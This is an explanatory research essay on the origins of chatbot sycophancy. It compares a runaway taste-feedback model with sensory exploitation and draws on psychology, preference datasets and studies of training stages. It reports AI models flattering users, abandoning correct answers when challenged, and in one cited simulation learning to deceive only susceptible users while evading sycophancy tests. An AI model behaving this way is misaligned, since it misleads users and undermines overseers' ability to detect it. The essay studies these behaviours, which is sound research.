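Moving tastes make the outcome depend on history. With fixed tastes and no reference data, the best-liked output wins even if it starts out rare. If tastes move quickly enough, a common output can win even though users initially preferred something else, because they come to like what they see most. In principle, a chatbot that flattered a lot for some unrelated reason could lead users to like flattery in this way.

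The mathematical model has limits that matter for sycophancy. It treats all users as having one average taste and assumes that this taste always moves towards what the trained model produces, which rules out resistance. Wei and colleagues discuss extensions with separate groups of users and with responses that level off. Taste and output also have built-in ceilings, since an output can't make up more than 100% of what a trained model produces. Lock-in means that taste and output move to one extreme and stop changing. A simpler pair of equations helps show when growth would continue without a ceiling.

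### A worked example

The following equations are an illustration, and all the numbers are hypothetical.

> dt = a(kp − t)
>
> dp = b(t − p) + c(p₀ − p)

Here t is the amount of flattery in the model's responses, and p is people's taste for agreement, measured as the amount of flattery that would satisfy it, so the two are on the same scale. The terms dt and dp are their rates of change.

In the first equation, training moves the model's flattery towards k times people's taste for it, at speed a. If k is more than 1, the model ends up flattering people more than they would like. The earlier calculation is a reason to expect this when developers optimise hard. Raters who chose agreement 60% of the time produced a model that agreed 76% of the time at β = 5, but only 39% at β = 1.

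In the second equation, the exposure effect, b, pulls taste towards the amount of flattery the model supplies, while c pulls it back towards p₀, the baseline it would have without chatbots. Some of the pull towards the baseline might come from friends and colleagues who keep disagreeing with people.

Let the baseline be 1, the overshoot 1.5, the pull back 0.2 and the training speed 1. The developer has already trained the model on people's baseline taste, so the starting point is t = 1.5 and p = 1. The table shows how the model's flattery changes under different exposure effects.

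| Exposure effect (b) | Flattery after 5 units of time | After 20 units | Resting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 1.91 | 2.65 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 2.32 | 5.13 | none |
| 0.6 | 2.73 | 9.86 | none it can reach |

With b = 0, people's taste stays at 1 and the model's flattery stays at 1.5. This is sensory exploitation. The model flatters people more than they want, but only because training overshoots.

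With b = 0.2, using the model increases people's taste for flattery, which increases the next model's flattery. Each increase is smaller than the last, and taste settles at 2 and flattery at 3, so this is bounded coevolution rather than runaway. The final model flatters twice as much as it would under exploitation, and people want twice as much flattery as they did at the start.

With b = 0.4, the pull back towards the baseline exactly cancels the extra push from each increase in taste, and both quantities rise at a steady rate forever. Any larger exposure effect makes them accelerate, which is runaway. At b = 0.6, flattery eventually doubles about every 13 units of time. Nothing in the equations stops this growth, so any limit would have to come from outside them. A real model's rate of agreement can't exceed 100%, though its praise could keep getting more lavish.

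With b = −0.2, people grow tired of flattery. Their taste for it falls to two thirds, and the model's flattery falls from 1.5 to 1. Training still overshoots their taste by the same factor. This case, resistance, leaves the model less sycophantic than exploitation would.

After 5 units of time, flattery has risen to 1.91 in the bounded case and 2.32 in the first unbounded one, and taste has risen in both. An observer who saw only those first rounds and did not know b, k and c would have no good way to tell whether the rise would level off.

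### When does the example run away?

The condition for runaway follows from a substitution. Suppose training keeps up with people's taste, so that t = kp. Replacing t in the second equation gives

> dp = c × p₀ − [c − b(k − 1)] × p

If the bracket is positive, an increase in taste slows its own growth, and taste settles at c × p₀ divided by the bracket. With b = 0.2, for example, the bracket is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, and taste settles at 0.2/0.1 = 2. If the bracket is negative, an increase in taste speeds up its own growth. Runaway therefore requires

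> b(k − 1) > c

The left side is the push from surplus flattery, which is the exposure effect multiplied by how far the flattery exceeds what people want. The right side is the pull back to the baseline. Setting the two sides equal gives the steady rise at b = 0.4.

The condition is the same if training lags behind taste. When the exposure effect, b, is zero or more, the speed of training, a, determines how fast flattery and taste change but not whether they settle. If resistance is so strong that b is below −(a + c), the equations no longer settle, and flattery and taste can swing up and down more and more widely.

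Changing tastes are therefore necessary for runaway but not sufficient. If b is zero, there is no runaway, however badly training overshoots. If b is positive but small, tastes change for a while and then settle. An experiment that found an exposure effect would rule out pure exploitation, but it would not show whether the loop was bounded.

A runaway also requires overshoot. If k is 1, the model supplies exactly as much flattery as people want, and using it gives them no reason to want more. With a small overshoot of k = 1.1, b would have to exceed 2 for a runaway, which is ten times the pull back. With k = 3, b would only have to exceed 0.1. By raising k, harder optimisation can turn a harmless exposure effect into a runaway one, even if people are no more impressionable than before.

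Deciding between the two explanations therefore also requires jointly measuring the exposure effect, the overshoot and the pull back over several rounds. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes how far research was from doing this even for recommender systems, which have a similar loop and a longer history. The data typically recorded what users chose at one moment, but not the earlier recommendations that had influenced them or how often platforms retrained their systems.

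### Where the comparison with animals strains

Fisher's process depends on inheritance, but a new version of a chatbot doesn't come with a new generation of users who have inherited a taste for agreement. Users' tastes can follow the model's behavior only if users learn them, so learning has to play the role that genetic covariance plays in animals.

Researchers in cultural evolution have considered this possibility for decades. In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*, Boyd and Richerson (1985) applied the methods of population biology to culture and described a cultural runaway process. It depends on people imitating those who show some visible sign of success. If imitators pick up both the sign and the habit of admiring it, the two can reinforce each other. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Hail Richerson & Boyd*, they compare the runaway that prestige can cause to the one that may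 have produced the peacock's tail.

*The Logic of Fashion Cycles* gives a simple model of how a trait and a preference for it can become correlated without genes. Each person can have the trait, the preference, both or neither, and people can copy the two separately. Those with the preference are more likely to copy the trait when they meet someone who has it. Those who have the trait without the preference are more likely to drop it. As a result, the trait and the preference can end up in the same people through copying, much as the genes for both end up in the same animals through mating.

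Replacing genes with culture can remove a runaway as well as create one. *Cultural sexual selection in monogamous human populations* compares models in which people acquire a trait or a preference from their culture with models in which they inherit it. If both are genetic, the covariance between them can make the equilibrium unstable and start a runaway. If the preference is genetic but the trait is cultural, the equilibrium is stable as long as the ideal trait lies between the average trait and the average popular trait.

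Chatbots also differ from both of these cultural models because nobody has to carry both the trait and the taste, since the chatbot flatters and the user likes it. *Runaway Sexual Selection Without Genetic Correlations* is closer in this respect. In its equations, a female's preference is her inherited preference plus a coefficient, Ψ, times the ornament of the male she has encountered. If Ψ is positive, more ornamented males make females want more ornament, and if it is negative, they make females want less. Even without genetic covariance, the process runs away when Ψ exceeds a threshold that depends on how selection acts on the males. Below the threshold, preferences still respond to the males but don't run away.

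Ψ plays roughly the role of b in the worked example, and measurements in animals suggest that its sign can't be assumed. In one species of field cricket, estimates of Ψ ranged from about −0.6 in some populations to 0.4 in others. Groups of chatbot users might differ too, and a single value of b would then hide both the people who come to want more flattery and those who tire of it. The parallel is incomplete, since male crickets inherit their songs, whereas a chatbot's manner depends on what its developers choose to train it on.

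The other large difference is that developers can control the strength of selection, whereas no one sets it for a wild peacock's tail. They choose how hard to optimise, which determines much of k, and whether to retrain at all. They can also penalise agreement or keep fixed data in the training mix. In practice, a company could quickly change the quantities that the worked example holds constant, for instance in response to bad press.

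Developers also decide whose taste counts. The example uses a single p for the people who talk to the model and the people who rate it, but these may be different people. Suppose that only a share q of the ratings reflects the changed taste of users, while the rest come from people whose taste is still at the baseline. Training then aims at a mixture of the two tastes, and the condition for runaway becomes

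> b(kq − 1) > c

With an overshoot of 1.5, the left side can be positive only if q is more than two thirds. If half of the ratings came from people with unchanged tastes and the exposure effect were 0.4, flattery would settle at 2 instead of rising without limit. Under pure exploitation, it would settle at 1.5.

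## Do people have a bias towards agreement that models did not create?

People rewarded praise and agreement long before chatbots supplied them, so the starting bias that both explanations need is real. The sensory exploitation explanation also requires that this old bias be strong enough to sway raters when agreement is unwarranted, and that it be the same bias raters have today. The evidence for these two claims is weaker.

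### Flattery before chatbots

Psychologists use the word ingratiation for attempts to win someone's favour by praising them, agreeing with their opinions or doing them favours. In *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, Gordon (1996) pooled the research on how well it works. On average, ingratiation slightly improved people's judgements of the ingratiator's performance and had a significantly larger effect on how much they liked the ingratiator.

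A forum article, *Political Skills which Increase Income*, lists Gordon's figures for separate tactics, based on 69 studies. They are given as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. People had a mild preference for praise (d = 0.31) and for agreement with their opinions (0.23), while doing favours had a d of only 0.05. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the praised group gives a higher rating than a random person from the comparison group about 59% of the time. For agreement, the figure is about 56%.

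The effect also depended on whether the person judging was the target of the flattery or a bystander. A chatbot user who presses thumbs-up is the target, while a contractor who rates a stranger's conversation is closer to a bystander, so the two may not have the same bias.

Flattery works less well on people who see through it, though it still works somewhat, according to the forum article. The article also reports that the average effect of ingratiation was negative in field studies, unlike in the laboratory. A reply in its comments points out that whether a study was done in the field or the laboratory no longer predicts the effect in Gordon's tables after controlling for transparency, meaning how obvious the flattery is. Colleagues may be better than strangers at spotting flattery. Someone who uses the same chatbot every day is more like a colleague than a stranger, which is one reason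 to take resistance to flattery seriously.

Noticing flattery may not cancel its effect, however. In an experiment described by HKUST (2010), people read a flattering leaflet from a department store. Readers tend to discount such flattery consciously, but the researchers found that a favourable automatic reaction could survive this correction. The American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals* adds that the automatic reaction was more influential than the conscious one. A rater who spots flattery and tries to allow for it might therefore still favour the flatterer.

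Computers can trigger the same response. In *Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997), 41 people worked with a computer on a cooperative task, and the computer gave each person sincere praise, flattery or generic feedback. People in the flattery group knew that the praise was unrelated to their performance, but they still reported better moods than the generic-feedback group, thought they had performed better, and had a higher opinion of both the interaction and the computer. Their responses were similar to those of people who received sincere praise.

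This experiment resembles Basolo's experiment with plastic swords, because it attached a new signal to something that normally lacked it and found that receivers already responded to it. Its groups of about 14 people were too small to estimate the size of the effect precisely. Flattery from a machine also doesn't always work. In *The negative effects of praise and flattery*, Prook, Janssen and Gualeni (2015) reported that praise and flattery could both backfire in casual video games.

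### What people choose to read

In most ingratiation research, people judge a flatterer they did not choose. Studies of selective exposure measure what people choose when they have options. In a typical experiment, participants state a view on an issue such as abortion and then select articles from a list of titles. Half of the articles support their view and half oppose it.

Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009) pooled these studies in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* and found a moderate preference for supporting information (d = 0.36). *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* reports that they pooled 91 studies and expresses the result as a ratio of 1.92 supporting items sought for every opposing one. That amounts to choosing the supporting item about 66% of the time.

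People showed a preference for agreement before chatbots existed, so chatbots did not create it. In a 1961 study, mothers said whether they thought genes or environment mattered more in child development and then chose between two speeches. They overwhelmingly chose the one that favoured their own view. But a 1965 review of 14 research reports found little support for a general preference for agreement, and later reviewers concluded that it appears more under some conditions than others.

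Hart and colleagues use two motives, defending one's views and getting things right, to explain when people prefer supporting information. The preference was stronger among closed-minded people and those committed to their view, and weaker when people were confident. It reversed when opposing information helped with a current goal. For example, people who expect to take part in a debate choose more of the other side's arguments because they can use them.

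Chatbot users also want answers for different purposes. A programmer whose code keeps crashing has an obvious use for a correction, while someone complaining about a flatmate may have less use for one. The same person could therefore prefer agreement in one conversation and correction in the next.

Recent experience can also affect how strongly people prefer agreement. In one experiment, people decided whether to extend a store manager's contract and then read information for or against their decision. Those who had read opposing information showed a stronger preference for supporting information afterward than those who had read supporting information. Agreement therefore seems to reduce the desire for more agreement over a few minutes, though months of it could have a different effect.

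### First meetings with an agreeing chatbot

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports three experiments with a total of 2,405 people in the United States. In the first, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers picked disputes in which the forum blamed the person asking but GPT-4o did not. Each participant read either GPT-4o's supportive reply or a version rewritten to side with the forum. In the second, 801 people read similar replies, but the researchers told some of them that a human had written the replies. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-round chat with a model that the researchers had instructed to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

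Participants rated the agreeing replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, they also trusted the agreeing model's competence 6% to 8% more and its integrity 6% to 9% more, and they rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. In the live chats, that 13% increase was about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale.

In the second experiment, participants gave higher ratings to replies they believed came from a human. Agreement again increased their ratings of quality and trust, and their willingness to return. This fits the older research, in which people liked agreement from other people as well as from machines.

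These differences mix a taste for agreement with a dislike of disapproval. The experiments had no neutral condition, partly because participants often read "neutral" replies as quiet approval. Someone might avoid a chatbot that calls their behaviour morally unacceptable without especially liking one that praises it. In the live chats, the critical model also had instructions to disapprove of whatever the participant had done, so some of its criticism was probably unfair, and rating unfair criticism poorly is not a bias.

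Participants may also have believed that the agreeing replies were more accurate. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports that people used words like "objective" and "fair" about as often for the agreeing model as for the critical one. Someone who thinks they were right in an argument will see a reply that agrees as sound judgement, so some of the preference may be what Shapira and colleagues call self-agreement.

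Ibrahim and colleagues included the neutral option in the study where 500 people chose among three chatbots, all versions of GPT-4o. Each participant described a personal situation and had three turns of conversation with each chatbot. Because GPT-4o tends to agree by default, the researchers used a second pass to remove validating language from the neutral version's replies.

The sycophantic version received 54.6% of the choices, well above the third expected if the three styles had been equally attractive. The paper's test statistic implies that the other two received about 25% and 20%, less than half as many each. The order in which people tried the chatbots made no detectable difference.

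The participants' reasons suggest a taste for agreement more than a mistake about accuracy. Those who picked the sycophantic version were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who picked the challenging version more often said that its advice was the most objective. Still, more than 45% of participants chose one of the less agreeable versions, so a large group did not share the average preference for agreement.

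Both sets of experiments concern personal problems, where people may gain more emotionally from validation and have less immediate use for a correction. They are good evidence of a bias in such conversations, but they can't show how strong the bias is when someone asks for help with a spreadsheet.

### What raters chose

Preference datasets cover a wider range of conversations and record the choices that developers can train on. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues took about 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic, and used a language model to label how the responses in each pair differed. They then tested which differences predicted the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the strongest predictors.

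A preference for warranted agreement could have produced the same result. In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta applied their method for separating warranted from unwarranted agreement to HH-RLHF and two other datasets.

The raters in the three datasets had different tasks. Crowdworkers for HH-RLHF chose the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves. Members of the public compared models and voted on Chatbot Arena's open website. Annotators in five countries provided ratings for Community Alignment, a dataset for studying how people's values differ. An AI grader scored every response from 0 (a strong challenge to the user's claim) to 6 (explicit validation). In a check of 299 responses, its judgement of whether the agreement was inappropriate matched the majority view of three human graders 92% of the time.

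The table shows how often raters preferred the more agreeable response. The last column gives this as a share of comparisons, excluding ties.

| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap in points | Wins without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

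Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the overall preference weak, and ties are the most common outcome in every dataset. But when the responses differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. This is almost the same as the hypothetical 60% that produced a very sycophantic model under heavy optimisation. However, the calculation behind that 60% figure assumed equally good responses and a false belief, and these comparisons include many valid claims and responses that differ in quality.

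The gap varies by type of claim. The next table shows it in percentage points for several types.

| Kind of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
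| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |

In HH-RLHF, raters favoured agreement with valid factual claims much more than agreement with invalid moral ones. Much of the belief-matching that Sharma and colleagues found in this dataset may therefore have been a preference for agreement with users who were right. But the gap for contested moral claims was also large, so accuracy probably doesn't explain all of the belief-matching.

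Chatbot Arena has the opposite pattern for moral claims. The gap was largest, at 23.4 points, when the user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid. In Community Alignment, this gap was slightly negative, meaning annotators leaned towards the response that agreed less.

This disagreement is so large that it is hard to attribute a single bias to all raters. Even the effect of higher stakes differed between datasets. From low-stakes to high-stakes claims, the gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena, fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF and stayed close to zero in Community Alignment. Across the datasets, raters favoured validation more when the user's message showed little openness to disagreement.

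Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions may explain some of the differences. A visitor to Chatbot Arena may vote for the response they like, while a Community Alignment annotator, working on a project about values, may judge more carefully. The Chatbot Arena result also fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that bias is greater when people rate responses to their own prompts. Someone who has just described their own quarrel is the target of any flattery in the response, like the targets Gordon compared with bystanders. But the datasets also differ in their prompts and models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rater's role.

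### Have chatbots already changed the taste?

Many participants in the 2026 experiments had presumably used chatbots before, so some of their preference for agreement could have come from that use. A biologist can compare túngara frogs with a related species whose males never make the attractive sound. The equivalent here would be a group of people who have never used a chatbot, but they probably also differ from users in age, work and attitudes to technology.

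One partial check is whether heavier users of AI have a stronger taste for agreement. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports that no personal trait, including AI use, significantly altered the effect of agreement on ratings of quality, trust or willingness to return. In a separate experiment with 391 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that participants felt more supported by a sycophantic chatbot than by a neutral one, and that the difference did not depend on how often they used AI.

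Exploitation predicts this result, while a strong exposure effect should produce a difference between light and heavy users. But the check is weak, because detecting such a difference takes many more participants than detecting an average effect. Frequency of use is also a poor measure of exposure to sycophancy, since someone who uses a chatbot only for code may encounter less flattery than someone who confides in it once a week. And people who dislike flattery may have stopped using chatbots or chosen blunter ones, which would make the effect of use harder to isolate.

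Anthropic published the HH-RLHF dataset in April 2022, seven months before the release of ChatGPT. Its raters had seen the early assistants they were rating, but they could not have spent years using popular chatbots. They still preferred the more agreeable response in 59% of the comparisons that were not ties. This is some of the best evidence that raters' choices leaned towards agreement before chatbots were widely used, although it is better evidence that raters liked warranted agreement than that they liked flattery.

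The gap is much smaller in the newer Community Alignment data than in HH-RLHF, but this is not good evidence that the taste for agreement has weakened, because the raters, instructions and conversations all changed between the two datasets. For the same reason, a larger gap would not have shown runaway.

The older psychological research has a similar limit. It establishes that the bias existed before chatbots, but it can't show whether the bias has grown since. A d of 0.31 for liking a person who praises you is not on the same scale as a 54.6% share in a three-way choice between chatbots, and measuring a change would require results from the same test in both periods.

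### Can a taste that varies still be fixed?

People's taste for agreement appears to vary. They seek opposing arguments before a debate and supporting ones when they feel challenged. Raters reward agreement with invalid moral claims in one dataset and slightly penalise it in another. This evidence fits poorly with the simplest form of the exploitation equations, which treats raters' taste for agreement as a single constant.

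A defender of exploitation can reply that a fixed disposition may produce different choices in different situations. Someone might always give the same weight to feeling validated and the same weight to being right, and still choose differently because an error has worse consequences in one conversation than in another. The exploitation explanation requires that using chatbots doesn't change those weights, which is compatible with a preference that varies from question to question.

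This reply saves the explanation but makes it harder to test. Suppose raters choose the agreeing response 70% of the time in conversations about personal conflicts and 50% of the time in conversations about factual questions. If a quarter of the rated conversations are about conflicts, raters choose agreement 55% of the time overall. If users start confiding in chatbots more and that share rises to three quarters, the overall figure becomes 65%. The next reward model would learn a larger bonus for agreement. To a developer watching only the average, it would look as if models had increased people's taste for agreement, as the runaway explanation predicts, even though nobody's taste had changed for either kind of conversation.

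## Does preference training turn the bias into model behaviour?

Both explanations hold only if training turns raters' bias into model behaviour. Experiments show that selection by preference can make a model more sycophantic. But in the open models that researchers have followed through training, most of the sycophancy was there before preference training began. Some of the sycophancy that preference training added to these models came from other AI models rather than directly from human taste.

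### Do rewards favour agreement?

Shapira and colleagues checked how often their mean-gap condition holds, meaning that agreeing responses score higher on average than correcting ones. They took factual questions and either added a mistaken belief, such as the idea that muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts. The researchers scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

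Agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The share was similar for three reward models ranging from 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. Training on human comparisons had therefore led these models to reward correcting the user's mistake on most prompts, but agreeing with it on a large minority.

The researchers then tested whether the scores predicted the effect of optimisation. A different model wrote several responses to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best one. Choosing from more responses made the winner more likely to be sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less likely where it favoured correction. This match is not very surprising, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the winners, but it does show that the bias carries over from one model's responses to another's.

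Shapira and colleagues also compared one open chatbot before and after reinforcement learning and found that it was more sycophantic afterwards. This is the study's most direct evidence, but it comes from a single pair of models. The reward scores are also hard to interpret, because the researchers used two sets of instructions to get the two kinds of response, and the agreeing responses may also have been warmer or more confident. A reward model that gives confident writing higher scores would then seem to reward agreement.

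Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) simulated an extreme case of bad feedback in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small chatbot over repeated rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by another language model, some of whom rewarded it for supporting bad decisions. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from the conversation and behave inappropriately only with them, even when they made up just 2% of users. Standard sycophancy tests often did not detect the change.

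Human raters' average preference for agreement is weak and varies between datasets, but it could still have a strong effect, because a model that can tell users apart can learn to exploit a bias that most of them don't have. However, the researchers simulated the susceptible users, so we can't infer from them how many real people would give such feedback.

### How much was there before preference training?

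Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy at each training stage in three small open models whose developers had published a checkpoint, or saved copy, after every stage. One test counted how often a model dropped a correct answer to a maths or medical question when a user argued with it. Another had the model give its view on politics, philosophy or language research after the user had stated theirs. The third scored whether the model's advice protected the user's self-image, for example by validating someone whom a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong. The table gives the scores as percentages, and higher scores mean more sycophancy.

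| Test | Model | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Change at preference stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops correct answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | −5.4 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | +3.3 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | −5.8 |
| Matches user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 0.0 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | +2.2 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | +7.2 |
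| Protects user's self-image | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | −2.4 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | +4.0 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | −0.8 |

Before preference training, the fine-tuned models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after it. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Across all nine, including those where the score fell, the average rise was about 0.3 points. The big increases in opinion-matching and in protecting users' self-image came earlier, mostly during supervised fine-tuning.

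The 92% figure slightly understates the importance of the preference stage. A model that didn't lean towards the user would score 50% on the opinion test, so only the part of the score above 50% measures the lean. By that measure, the fine-tuned Tülu 3 already had 83% of its later lean, so preference training still added only a minority of it.

OLMo 3's opinion-matching rose most, by 11.7 points, in the stage that rewards checkable answers, which comes after preference training. The cause is unclear, since raters have no obvious influence on that stage.

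To see which data might be responsible, Yang and colleagues found a direction in each model's internal activity that separates agreeing answers from disagreeing ones. They then measured how strongly samples of the training data activated it. Fine-tuning and preference data had similar average scores in two of the three families, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. The four highest-scoring datasets in every family were fine-tuning datasets.

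However, counting examples may understate the effect of the preference stage, because DPO learns from the difference between two responses. In all three families, the preferred responses activated the sycophancy direction more than the rejected ones, so the preference data pushed towards agreement. A few comparisons that all favour agreement could have more effect than a much larger number of ordinary examples.

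### Where did the earlier sycophancy come from?

Researchers disagree about whether models are sycophantic straight after pre-training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that four of five base models followed misleading cues on about 0.2–4% as many question pairs as their finished versions did. This would mean that sycophancy comes almost entirely from later training.

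*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) reports nearly the opposite. On questions that both versions of Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly without a cue, the base model followed a misleading cue 81% of the time and the finished model 58%. Three other base models followed the cue much more often than their finished versions, and in the remaining two families the difference was not statistically significant. The prompt format seems to matter a great deal. When the researchers presented the questions as a chat, four of the base models rarely got the answer right even without a cue, and three of those four followed the cue less often than their finished versions.

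Treating sycophancy as two behaviours resolves some of the disagreement. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 checkpoints from five model families on multiple-choice questions. In one condition, the question came with a claim such as "I think the answer is B". Every base model shifted towards the claimed answer, and shifted more when the claim came from a professor than from a stranger who was usually wrong. Models seem to learn this kind of deference in pre-training, and it may be partly reasonable, since a professor's claim is some evidence about the answer.

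In another condition, the model answered first and the user then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their correct answers, while the finished models dropped more than half of the answers they had held least firmly. In Tülu 3, this behaviour was strongest after supervised fine-tuning and preference training reduced it, but in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage. Yang and colleagues found that base models often gave way when challenged, but the users in their study went on to offer reasons and citations, which may have affected the models differently from a bare objection.

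The broadest survey, *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026), tested 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages. It gave each model a short moral scenario, supplied the model's first verdict, and had a user push back. In most lineages, the model already gave in before any fine-tuning. Later training typically changed the rate at which models gave in by about 11 percentage points, upward in some lineages and downward in others.

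But sycophancy that appears before fine-tuning didn't necessarily come from ordinary web text. In OLMo 3 7B, the effect of an opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps, just after the developers added instruction-style data to the last part of pre-training. In Apertus, whose pre-training also included some instruction-style text, the effect stayed low until fine-tuning.

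Huang and Cai also looked at which scenarios a model gave way on, and preference training had a much larger effect on this pattern than on average sycophancy. They used each checkpoint to predict the finished model's pattern, and scored the predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 means the checkpoint's response to pressure added nothing to the prediction. For six finished models, the base model scored at most 0.15, while the checkpoint after preference training scored 0.85–0.98. The later checkpoint has an advantage because it is so close to the end of training, but on the route to OLMo 3 7B Instruct, a similar score still rose from 0.53 after fine-tuning to 0.92 after preference training. Preference training can therefore change which scenarios a model is sycophantic in, even when its average sycophancy barely changes.

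### Sycophancy without a preference for agreement

One test of OLMo 3 shows a much larger increase in sycophancy at the preference stage than Yang and colleagues found. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked the model 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged each answer in 11 ways. The fine-tuned model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time after it. Yang and colleagues may have found a smaller increase because they used harsher, escalating rebuttals, to which the fine-tuned model already gave way about 60% of the time.

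This is weaker evidence than it first appears that preference training exploits a taste for agreement, because no person chose between the responses in the data that caused most of the increase. OLMo 3's developers had a large model, Qwen3-32B, write all the preferred responses in that part of the data and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, write all the rejected ones. They relied on the large model's responses usually being better, but it was also 22.5 times as likely as the tiny one to give in when challenged.

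When Blank and colleagues trained a model on this part of the data alone, it gave in 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels so that the tiny model's responses counted as preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%. They then trained 15 more models on responses from other pairs of teachers. The log ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates.

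Training on the preference comparisons made the model more sycophantic, even though a reward that simply favoured agreement could not have been learned from them. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and only 11 in the whole dataset involved a user correcting a fact. An AI judge found slightly less agreement in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones. When exactly one of the two responses endorsed a user's false premise, that response was preferred only 10.6% of the time.

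Contrasting preferred responses with rejected ones was an important cause of the rise in sycophancy. Training the fine-tuned model only to imitate the preferred responses raised sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did. Six other methods that learn from the contrast raised it at least as much as DPO.

The effect also depended on how the developers had made their data. For Tülu 3's official preference data, GPT chose among responses from many models, and training on this data slightly reduced sycophancy. When Blank and colleagues replaced those responses with ones from the two Qwen models, training more than doubled sycophancy. A rise in sycophancy at the preference stage therefore doesn't by itself show that anyone preferred to hear agreement.

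AI judges can add sycophancy more directly, through the instructions they follow. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched a list of 3,602 values for ones likely to make a judge favour sycophantic responses, and picked 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Claude Opus then wrote a grading rubric for each. Some went well beyond the value they were named after. Under the social harmony rubric, the judge was supposed to reward responses that avoid contentious corrections, even when the user has the facts wrong.

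The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B with judges that followed these rubrics, and other copies with judges that followed rubrics for the opposite values. After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time and the second 36.93%, a difference of 2.95 points. Training with a neutral rubric gave a rate of 37.89%, so emphasising the values added about 2 points. For 20 values picked at random, the effect went in both directions.

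The effect is small, even though the researchers chose the values to maximise it. The gap grew from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.07 after 250 and 1.66 after 500. This growth is more informative than the size of the effect because the rubrics never changed, so all of it came from optimisation against a fixed bias.

### Are the open models a fair test?

The stage-by-stage studies have an important weakness as evidence about human tastes, because much of the preference data in these open models did not come from people. Tülu 3's developers used a GPT judge, and OLMo 3's did too for most of the data that did not come from the two Qwen models. Yang and colleagues are right that preference training added little sycophancy in these recipes, but their results for at least two of the three model families provide little evidence about what happens when human raters choose.

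Large commercial products can learn from their users directly. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict when Meta AI users would react to a response with a heart. Users did this for only about 0.1% of responses, often in conversations about companionship or personal writing. They then trained versions of a chatbot partly on this reward and released them to randomly chosen users. Giving the reward a light weight in training raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7%, and a heavier weight raised it by 28%.

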